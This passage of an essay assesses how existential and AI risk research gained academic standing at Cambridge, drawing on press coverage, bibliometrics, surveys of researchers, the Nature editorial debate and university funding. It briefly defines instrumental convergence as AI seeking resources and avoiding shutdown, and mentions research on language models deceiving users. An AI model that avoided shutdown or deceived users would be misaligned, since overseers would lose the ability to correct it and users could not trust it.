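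Price's original question, what better place than Cambridge, reads differently if donors were buying standing that the ideas had not earned, as Tiku's article leads one to suspect. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that the movement's online forums had become a substitute for peer review, "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". One student organiser had planned to avoid approaching professors who did not share his group's views, to guard against "reputational hazards".

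Yet the article is also evidence of growing acceptance. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but because of ChatGPT and later models, he had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety. He mentioned with some satisfaction that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as "a regular Stanford class".

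Cambridge hardly figures in Tiku's article. She named Tallinn, but only as one of the donors who had helped to move "doomsayers" from the margins of the technology industry into the mainstream. She quoted no researcher from CSER or CFI. The omission does not prove much, because an American newspaper writing about American campuses would naturally call Americans first. Still, she was able to write a long article about universities and extinction from AI with little reference to Cambridge, eleven years after CSER's founders announced their plan. She also cited Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, who had written that when the foundation began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, working on it brought little status or money. If he was right, CSER had not done much to change that in four years.

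Some later hostile coverage makes a different objection. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, April 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies flood public debate with future dangers for a similar purpose. Journalists who wrote about Terminator studies thought the idea of existential risk too silly to matter, whereas he thinks it matters a great deal and serves the wrong people. In Sandberg's terms, the objection has moved from absurdity towards politics, though the idea has not necessarily gained respect.

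Academic rank still counts in these arguments. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticised a documentary for placing Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She gave Li the title of professor and called Yudkowsky the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. A Cambridge chair would protect someone from that put-down, which lends some support to the founders' strategy. But critics could just as easily cite professors who disagree with the argument itself, and *Nature* lent similar authority to the other side with a 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday.

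Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who were shown apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its immediate dangers, the University of Zurich reported in 2025. This is evidence against a common complaint about the coverage, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Timnit Gebru, formerly a leader of Google's work on AI ethics, told Tiku that the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". Her complaint is also about who gets attention and money, which the study of readers' views didn't address.

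### Counting loss of control in the news

A few memorable headlines can mislead, so researchers have tried to measure press coverage more systematically. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the study that covers the relevant years. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016 for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and found about 8,000. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked whether it was optimistic or pessimistic and which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed, including the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

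The share of AI articles mentioning that fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz then trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs, applied it to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar trend. Optimistic articles about AI still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

Coverage of AI as a whole took off in late 2009, three years before CSER was announced, which complicates any account that begins in Cambridge. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures. Horvitz had chaired that panel with Selman, so he was well placed to notice the timing and perhaps inclined to. The newspaper had reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.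 So when AI researchers raised the subject, it could reach the front page without a Cambridge centre or a joke about "Terminator studies".

Fast and Horvitz report no break at 2012 and do not credit Cambridge with the trend, but their data could not have revealed an effect as small as a few extra articles prompted by CSER. They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Some of these are probably mistakes, because a single worker's vote was enough to apply a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, about a fifth of those that depended on this rule were wrong.

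The newest studies are far larger, but they start too late. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model, picked out 16,312 that reported harm or danger from AI and sorted the harms into categories. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of these articles. Societal risks such as job losses and election fakery appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%.

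Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs only moderately well, so the team reported just the six categories in which the model had caught at least 70% of the cases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It found that 20.0% of the articles in American outlets reported risks from "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That figure looks much higher, but the category, which comes from the AI risk repository, includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as machines that destroy humanity. The 20% is therefore a very poor measure of coverage of AI risk in Tallinn's sense. Within the category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about guardrails and right-leaning ones about extinction.

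Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a statistical model to find clusters of words with related meanings in 371,312 newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024. One cluster, which they labelled "X-risk Campaigns", included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Another, "Dystopia", consisted almost entirely of variants of "science fiction" and "dystopian". Journalists evidently still referred to films and novels, although the model does not distinguish between writers who mention science fiction to mock the worry, to explain it or to defend it.

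Most AI coverage was not about extinction or robots. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI took off, and found that journalists wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists complain privately that journalists are obsessed with "killer robots", but it finds some support in the research for the opposite complaint, that journalists are too easy on the industry. The complaint about killer robots may arise because people who work on AI remember the Terminator pictures better than other coverage.

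Even a clear jump in coverage in 2012 would not have settled much, because the volume of coverage is a poor measure of respect. A count of mentions of loss of control that November would have included Hill's column and the superhero scholar's letter as gains for the subject. It would be more useful to know whether journalists quoted CSER's own staff or only Rees and Hawking, who were already famous. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examines the sources quoted in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but only for generative AI, a decade too late to show the centre's first effect on the press.

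## Evidence from scholarly publications and surveys of researchers

Scholars decide whether a subject has academic legitimacy, mainly through what they publish and cite. By that measure, existential risk has gained considerable legitimacy since 2012. In surveys, many AI researchers also give extinction a sizeable probability, although in 2023 the editors of *Nature* still called such talk fearmongering. Cambridge's contribution to the change is harder to identify in the data.

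### Counting the literature

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues published the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, a study of its literature through publication records. They found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work.

They sorted these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more often other documents cite it. For example, two papers might both cite Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk, which 200 documents in the collection cite, and a study of volcanic ash, which only four cite. The Bostrom article would add 1/200 to the strength of their link, and the ash study would add 1/4, or fifty times as much. The weighting makes sense because nearly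 everyone in the field cites Bostrom, while two authors who both cite the ash study are probably working on the same problem.

A program then grouped the strongly linked documents into clusters. The team dropped documents with few or no links to the rest and voted to remove clusters whose documents used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original set, in ten clusters: foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

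The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's documents usually concern AI, which would mean two or three in 2010 and about forty in 2023. Forty papers a year is still a tiny literature compared with machine learning, where a single conference, ICLR, received more than 18,000 submissions for 2026.

Not all of the AI papers support the worry about AI risk. In some, researchers argue that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention. Others cover more immediate problems, such as AI in government offices, or the moral status of digital minds. The critical papers are almost as good evidence of legitimacy as the sympathetic ones, because scholars don't usually write journal articles against ideas they consider unworthy of discussion.

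### Where Cambridge appears

Jehn and colleagues name CSER as one of four institutions where many of the most prolific authors work. The others are FHI at Oxford, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. The two most prolific authors, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, made their careers in the field at the last two institutions, neither of which is part of a famous university.

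Cambridge falls further behind when works are ranked by influence. The works that stand out on citations and on OpenAlex's relevance score are Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a rival explanation for the growth of interest in AI risk, has more citations than any of them. Rees contributed to the 2008 volume, but he did so four years before he helped propose CSER.

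This ranking is a little unfair to CSER. Its first group of researchers arrived in 2015, so Bostrom's article had a thirteen-year head start, and people often cite the paper that coined a term without using anything else in it. Still, CSER had been publishing for several years when *The Precipice* appeared, and no work from Cambridge ranks alongside that book.

University shares would help show how much of the literature comes from Cambridge, but OpenAlex does not record affiliations below the university level, so its data cannot be used to distinguish a CSER philosopher from a Cambridge engineer with no connection to the centre. National shares are less ambiguous. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications, and few came from outside the richer countries.

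The reviewers also had a stake in the field. Three of the nine worked at CSER and two at ALLFED, according to the affiliations Jehn and colleagues list, so most of the team came from two of the four institutions singled out in the review. One of the three from CSER, Lalitha Sundaram, had worried in her first week there that people would take it for a vanity project. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI risk, funded the research. An anonymous referee of the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), thought the methods solid but noted that the researchers relied heavily on their own judgement to classify articles, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. None of this casts much doubt on a fifteenfold rise. It is a stronger reason for caution about the team's conclusion that the field is "now firmly established", because people working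 in a young field would like that to be true.

The choice of search terms matters more for AI risk. Researchers worried about extinction may write a paper on how to stop a language model from deceiving its users without ever using the phrase "existential risk". The search would miss that paper even if it appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, where it would be good evidence of academic standing. The search would also miss the large amount of technical work that researchers post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for such research. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only a small fraction of AI alignment research in ordinary academic channels. The forum posts are not evidence of academic legitimacy. If anything, they resemble the cold-fusion papers that never reached refereed journals, although many alignment researchers probably just prefer to publish quickly.

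The search also returns too many documents. Authors sometimes use "existential risk" for threats to a single company or industry, and some of the 150 documents from 2023 mention the subject only in passing.

### Did the growth begin with Cambridge?

The growth in these publications after 2012 does not by itself show that CSER had an effect. The number of documents rose from 10 to 150 in thirteen years, or about 23% a year, and a literature growing steadily at that rate since 2010 would look much the same with or without a new centre in 2012.

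A second count also puts the start of the growth in publications too early for CSER to have caused it. For *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) searched two commercial databases for papers up to 2024. Scopus returned 455 results for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science returned 244 and 76. Sundaram and Mani date the "drastic increase" from around 2010. Both work at CSER and had no reason to choose a date that gives it less credit.

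CSER's own research can't have contributed much before 2016, since papers take time to write and review. Its name could have encouraged other scholars sooner, but they already had the term "global catastrophic risk" from the 2008 volume, and FHI had been working since 2005. Some of the growth must also come from scholars who had long studied pandemics or climate and began using the new term for their work.

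Individual clusters grew for their own reasons. Work on food security after a catastrophe began to grow quickly in 2015, and most of the later papers in that cluster build on two from that year, one by Denkenberger and a co-author and the other by Baum, Denkenberger and others. The number of papers on pandemics rose sharply in 2020 because of COVID-19, while the total for the whole field fell.

A growing number of papers also doesn't by itself show that a subject has won respect, because a centre with a dozen researchers can add a dozen papers a year without changing the mind of anyone outside it. Better evidence would be a rise in papers on the subject by scholars who had attended CSER's workshops but never worked there, compared with similar scholars who had not attended.

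### Signs of uptake

Academics and their institutions gave a few direct signs of accepting work from Cambridge. CSER held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. *Futures*, an established journal, published many of the papers in a special issue. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced the issue in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, which named Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard as universities where courses or workshops covering existential risk had begun. They did not claim that CSER had caused this.

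*Futures* is one of the most common outlets for the literature, and its special issue is probably the clearest case of a journal taking up the subject through Cambridge. The issue did less for AI risk. It covered volcanoes, geoengineering, chemical weapons and urban planning, and the passage on general AI that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote from it is by critics who call speculation about machines overtaking humans "somewhat premature". The editors treated this as a useful warning against too narrow a focus. In the wider literature, Jehn and colleagues found *Futures* only in the foundations cluster, while *AI & Society*, another common outlet, appeared only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

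A more telling case for AI risk is a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Stephen Cave of CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They argued that people worried about AI's present effects and those worried about its distant ones had good reason to work together, because decisions made now may limit later ones. The editors of a Nature-branded journal read by AI researchers took long-term risk seriously enough to publish two Cambridge authors on it.

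CSER also built TERRA, a bibliography of research on existential risk. People judge whether papers are relevant, and a machine-learning model uses their judgements to look for other relevant ones. Jehn and colleagues found the same upward trend in TERRA as in their own data, which makes the trend more credible because human readers had checked TERRA's papers for false positives. TERRA shows that Cambridge helped to organise the field, but it is weaker evidence of outside respect, because a centre can compile a bibliography of its own subject even if outsiders don't respect its work.

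Citations of the two centres' main papers would be the most natural measure, but neither review gives separate totals for them, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has more than 680 entries, includes a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh on what could cause human extinction and a study of extinction from AI by RAND, the American policy research organisation. Sundaram and Mani wrote their review at the request of the United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. The Council, which represents the world's scientific academies, would probably not have turned to CSER if it thought the centre unreliable, but the commission was for an introduction to global catastrophic risks in general.

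### What AI researchers believe

Surveys provide more direct evidence of what AI researchers thought, and they were the people a cosmologist and a philosopher were least likely to impress. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, just as the founders were announcing CSER. The respondents put the chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Müller and Bostrom were both at FHI, and their four groups were not a random sample of AI researchers. But the result suggests that many experts already thought the danger substantial before CSER had any research staff.

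The survey evidence also makes it harder to say that the field dismissed the worry. People may say things in a questionnaire that they would not say at a conference, and Price's theory of reputation traps would predict this gap. Legitimacy depends on what people can say and work on openly, which need not change together with the beliefs that surveys measure.

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest series of such surveys. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome described as extremely bad, such as human extinction. In 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median among the 1,321 who answered was again 5%, and the mean was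 16.2%. A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The median therefore hardly changed in seven years, while both Cambridge centres were active and AI improved enormously. But the share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. This is some of the best evidence that the subject gained standing among AI researchers, although the questionnaire's definition of safety research covered much more than extinction. Nobody asked the respondents why their views had changed, and ChatGPT is an obvious possible reason.

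Newer surveys are smaller or ask something different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is close to a direct measure of legitimacy, and the result is encouraging for the founders. Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central idea in the field for well over a decade. It is the argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which may be because reading the arguments makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to read them.

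*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and then answer again. The organisers asked 272 international experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then the centralisation of power with 23.5%. "Dangerous capabilities", probably the nearest category to Tallinn's worry, drew 21.6%, the same as the loss of a shared sense of reality. These results suggest that experts consider the danger one of several leading concerns, though the five-year limit will have discouraged anyone who expects it later from choosing it.

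Such figures depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction from AI are presumably more worried than most. Surveys of researchers may have some of the same bias if those who care about the subject are more likely to reply.

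In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) described the issue as having moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". The researchers had put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' answers are not direct evidence of scholars' opinions. The human figures used for comparison still came from the 2023 survey, so the standard evidence on researchers' beliefs is now three years old and predates most of the AI systems in use.

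### The *Nature* editorial

In June 2023, eleven years after the founders proposed CSER, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". They also suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

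This could badly damage a project to make a subject respectable among scientists. Few institutions have more influence over what counts as serious science, and a young researcher who hoped to publish there could easily have been discouraged from working on the subject. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar criticism a month earlier, urging people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Their university had by then housed FHI for eighteen years, so affiliation with a famous university had evidently not persuaded even all of its own academics.

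The editorial's call for scientists to stop talking about the subject is also evidence that they were discussing it. In reply to critics who wanted the debate to focus on present harms, Brauner and Chan (2023) pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that in May 2023 more than 100 professors of AI had joined company executives and others in signing a public statement on the risk of extinction. The signatories called for the risk to have priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Scholars of similar rank were on both sides by this time, whereas in 2008 the AAAI panel had been sceptical overall.

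Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They complained first that the editors seemed to think people could not worry about two things at once. They argued that near and distant dangers are connected. If addictive algorithms damage mental health, for example, people will be less able to deal with every other threat.

Price and Connelly's second complaint was that *Nature*'s editors had misjudged how sure one must be before dismissing a possible catastrophe. They cited the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it nearer one in 100. Because AI might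 threaten eight billion people, Price and Connelly wanted a much stricter standard. They suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk. They wrote that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out AI catastrophe with that much confidence.

That October, Price (2023) developed the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and gave it a slogan: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He had already applied this rule to warnings of catastrophe in general, weighing the resources an inquiry would need against the loss it might prevent. He added that the burden of proof is uneven, as in a criminal trial, and that people who want to dismiss the risk must make a far stronger case than people who want to examine it, even if those dismissing it are experts.

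The argument works well against outright dismissal. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is 500,000 times the aviation standard, and even an estimate of one in 1,000 would be 10,000 times the standard. Someone can be very sceptical about superintelligence and still agree that the subject deserves study.

But nobody could have the knowledge that the aviation standard requires. Regulators can count accidents across more than 36 million airline flights a year. There is no comparable record for machines more capable than humans, and no amount of research could establish that the danger is below one in 10 million. Taken literally, the rule would require people to keep investigating forever, however weak the case for the danger became.

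Price screens out frivolous warnings by listening to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". This helped his case in 2023, when many leading AI scientists were worried. It would have helped much less in 2012, when the obvious experts were the kind of people who had sat on the AAAI panel. An appeal to experts works only after a subject has gained some standing among them, so it could not have first won that standing for AI risk.

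The slogan also leaves open how much attention a risk should get once it has met the threshold, which was a large part of the editors' complaint. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the May statement, puts the objection better than *Nature* did. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been calling for the data centres to be shut down. Price accepted that money and time are limited, but thought this was a reason to study near and distant risks together, to avoid inefficient specialisation.

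Price did not adequately answer the editors' point about technology companies. He objected that they were impugning scientists' motives. But if talk of extinction weakens regulation, that is a harm of discussing the subject, whatever anyone's motives, and anyone applying Price's rule has to count it. The Zurich experiments are somewhat reassuring because readers who saw apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to immediate harms, but the experiments did not test the effect on legislators.

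In October 2023, *Nature* published a letter from Price and Connelly, the director of CSER, with a title saying that AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well. The journal had earlier told people to stop talking about the subject. In his own article, Price supported his claim that the people raising the alarm were "not fringe figures" by naming Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. He did not appeal to Cambridge, and he mentioned CFI only as an example of a centre that studied both kinds of risk.

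## Evidence from the university's own commitments

A university that creates a professorship gives up money, space or freedom of choice, and the decision may bind it for decades, whereas scholars and journalists can change their minds about a subject without giving up anything. Such commitments are therefore better evidence of acceptance than a university lending its name. By late 2026 Cambridge had given the study of catastrophic risk an institutional home, a master's degree, a doctoral programme and a named chair. Outside funders paid for most of those whose funding source is known, and none of the titles refers to AI or extinction.

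### What different commitments cost

A university commits very little by lending its name, at least until something goes wrong. It commits more by providing rooms and administrative help, but it can reassign these, and even an institute as well known as FHI lost its home in 2024. Fixed-term posts usually end when the grant does. A degree is a stronger commitment, because university committees have to approve it, staff have to teach everyone they admit, and the university's name goes on graduates' certificates. But students pay fees, so a university can open a popular course without thinking highly of its subject.

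With an endowed post, a donor gives a capital sum, the university invests it, and the income pays a professor's salary indefinitely. The university has to keep filling the post long after the founders have retired. Recurrent money, which a university gives a subject from its general income year after year, is stronger evidence still, because other departments would gladly have spent it. (The order of these last two is debatable, since a university can cut a budget more easily than it can abolish an endowed chair.)

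The Cambridge University Reporter (2025), the university's official gazette, published proposals for two professorships in the same issue. The Irish government had endowed the one in Irish history with £3.6 million, while the Faculty of Economics would pay for the one in economic history from existing resources. The faculty needed someone to teach a core part of its degree and would otherwise have had to rely on outside lecturers. Irish history is a respectable subject, so needing a donor is not a sign of stigma, but a faculty's decision to spend its own budget on a chair is clearer evidence of how much it wants the subject.

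The table places Cambridge's record on this scale, from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Kind of commitment | What Cambridge did | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the name | Announced CSER, November 2012 | Tallinn (seed gift) |
| Space and administration | Opened the Institute for Technology and Humanity, November 2023 | No budget announced |
| Fixed-term posts | CSER researchers, from 2015 | Templeton World Charity Foundation and other donors |
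| | CFI researchers, from 2016 | Mainly the Leverhulme Trust (£10 million) |
| | CSER director, from July 2023 | Future of Life Institute ($1 million grant) |
| | Two assistant professors, advertised in 2024 for four years | Not stated |
| | A further assistant professor, advertised for a 2026 start, for three years | Not stated |
| Degrees | MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, first students October 2025 | Not stated, apart from fees |
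| | PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, open to applicants for 2027 | Not stated, apart from fees |
| Endowed post | Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk, 2025 | Carl Feinberg |
| Recurrent money | None announced | |

### Who paid for the centres

CSER's first money came from Tallinn, as the University of Cambridge acknowledges on its fundraising page. In July 2015, CSER and FHI won a joint £1 million grant for research on machine intelligence. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Musk and Open Philanthropy provided the money and the Future of Life Institute awarded it. This funding is not good evidence that the subject had won new respect, because Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Musk was already well known for his warnings about AI.

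The Leverhulme Trust funds research across the academic disciplines and had no such stake in the subject. Its £10 million still made up most of CFI's funding when Cambridge described the centre for a national research assessment in 2021. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* lists the Nuffield Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation among the smaller funders. Most of these bodies take applications from scholars in ordinary subjects, so their support suggests that CFI had become respectable to fund.

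The Leverhulme award is slightly weaker evidence of AI risk's academic legitimacy than it first appears, for two reasons. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to a press release carried by the Future of Life Institute, so an odd subject was less of a handicap than in most competitions. CFI's subject was also AI in general, including its benefits. However, CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits the proposal jointly to CSER and CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, so some of the university's established scholars were willing to work on it.

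After funding CSER's first large programme, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a second, which Rees directed from December 2019 to November 2022. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* gives these dates, and its project summary describes the earlier programme as a successful pilot. A second grant is better evidence than a first because the funder has seen the results of the first.

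More than ten years after Cambridge announced CSER, the centre depended on an outside charity even to pay its director. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a grant of $1,000,000. It says the institute's support allowed CSER to fund the post for five years, and that without that support "it wouldn't have been possible to recruit a Director". Connelly came from Columbia University to take up the post in July 2023.

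Connelly did not stay for five years. By late October 2024 Cambridge was looking for a successor for an initial term of one year, who could work part-time or on secondment. The duties listed in the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) included raising funds and leading the effort to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so CSER's place there was evidently still not secure.

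The university must have put in some money of its own. Price held an established chair in philosophy throughout CSER's early years. Two of CFI's project leaders, Marta Halina and Anna Alexandrova, had joined the university's staff before the Leverhulme award and held academic posts in the history and philosophy of science. Their time was a contribution, although Cambridge would presumably have employed all three anyway.

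Cambridge does not appear to have announced that it pays for any post or budget at CSER from general income, as it does in other subjects. For example, it funded a professorship of management studies that began in 2021 from the business school's trading income and recurrent money from the "Chest", the university's central fund. Some of the assistant professors' salaries at CSER may come from similar sources, since the adverts name no funder. The end of CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant will be a useful test of the university's commitment, because Cambridge should soon have to find another donor, pay for more of CFI itself or let it shrink.

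### The new institute and its staff

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER and CFI together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose staff build AI systems, to form the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. The university's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, quotes the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, on ensuring that technologies "do not exceed and overwhelm human capacities and human needs", and warns that the worst cases "could be existential".

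In 2012 the university announced a proposal by three individuals, and by 2023 Vice-Chancellor Prentice was presenting their subject as part of Cambridge's work. The subject had gained standing, although vice-chancellors launch many institutes and Prentice's phrase was broad enough to include excessive phone use.

The material gain is harder to see, because the announcement gave no budget. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes its purpose as "co-locating" the three centres so that their staff will collaborate. They also share administrators. In January 2025 CSER counted the institute's manager among its staff, and CSER's centre coordinator was also the institute's deputy manager. CSER was still not a large centre after joining the institute. Below its director and deputy director, it had ten research associates and assistants in January 2025, compared with eight researchers in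 August 2016.

The assistant professorships were a step up from research posts, because their holders teach and examine for a Cambridge degree. CSER (2024) advertised two in July 2024 and had to advertise them again in September. According to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024), the posts had funding for four years "in the first instance". They seem to have gone to Charlotte Hammer, an infectious-disease epidemiologist, and Alexandru Marcoci, who focuses on AI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes Marcoci's research as covering AI's impact on social and democratic institutions, a different concern from Tallinn's worry about losing control of AI.

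The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, for another post with applications due in February 2026, promised funding for only three years. Other recent vacancies were also temporary. The university's *Teaching Associate* advertised a fixed-term job supporting the master's course, and its *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered work on a programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder. Such public funding is usually a good sign of acceptance, but this programme aims to give civil servants better access to research in general, so the funding is stronger evidence that CSER has become a trusted partner than that the state has accepted its subject.

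S.M. Amadae became CSER's director in March 2025, initially for one year. She is a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki, so her job security came from Finland. She was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* carried news of a course on nuclear weapons, so Cambridge must have extended her term. The institute's *Academic staff* lists Stephen Cave and Anna Korhonen as running the institute together in 2026, Cave as also academic director of CFI, and Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director.

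### The degrees

The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's course, took its first students in October 2025. A degree does more for the careers of people who study neglected risks than a public lecture can, because it gives graduates a qualification that employers can recognise and gives lecturers a regular reason to be at the university. If the course lasts, CSER could eventually make the same argument that won the economists their chair, that the university needs someone to teach its students.

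Cambridge evidently plans to continue the course, since applications for entry in October 2027 opened in September 2026. It called the course "popular" when recruiting the extra assistant professor, but gave no student numbers. The careers of the first graduates will be better evidence, especially if universities with no ties to CSER hire them to work on catastrophic risk.

Cambridge was awarding degrees in the ethics of AI, through CFI, years before it offered one in catastrophic risk. CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society, which Cambridge described as the first in Britain on the ethics of AI, was going into its fourth year when the institute opened in 2023. CFI had found plenty of demand from technology companies, lawyers and public bodies, and it makes sense that a course on problems they already faced would come first.

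In its MPhil syllabus, the University of Cambridge is unusually frank about the field's weaknesses. It promises to teach students "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" and the difficulty of doing rigorous research on unprecedented risks. Even if this is a sign that the subject still has a reputation to repair, a field whose students are examined on its faults is much healthier than cold fusion was when its researchers avoided criticising one another.

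The PhD could provide more evidence about the rest of the university, because it needs people outside CSER to spend time on theses about catastrophic risk and attach their names to them. Its students will work under specialists from a wide range of Cambridge disciplines, and the University of Cambridge gives public health and AI governance as examples of what they might study. If computer scientists agree to supervise work on loss of control, that will be much stronger evidence than a vice-chancellor's speech.

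### How Rees's reputation brought in a chair

Carl Feinberg, who made a fortune from financial software and already supported theoretical physics, gave CSER the endowment for the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* puts the endowment at several million dollars. For comparison, besides the Irish history post, a recent Cambridge chair in cancer medicine needed £4.2 million.

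According to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* (the fundraisers' term for patiently courting a donor), Feinberg came to the centre through "deep respect for his friend" Rees and asked for Rees's name to be part of the title. Feinberg also remarked that academic luminaries are often brilliant, "some almost magically so".

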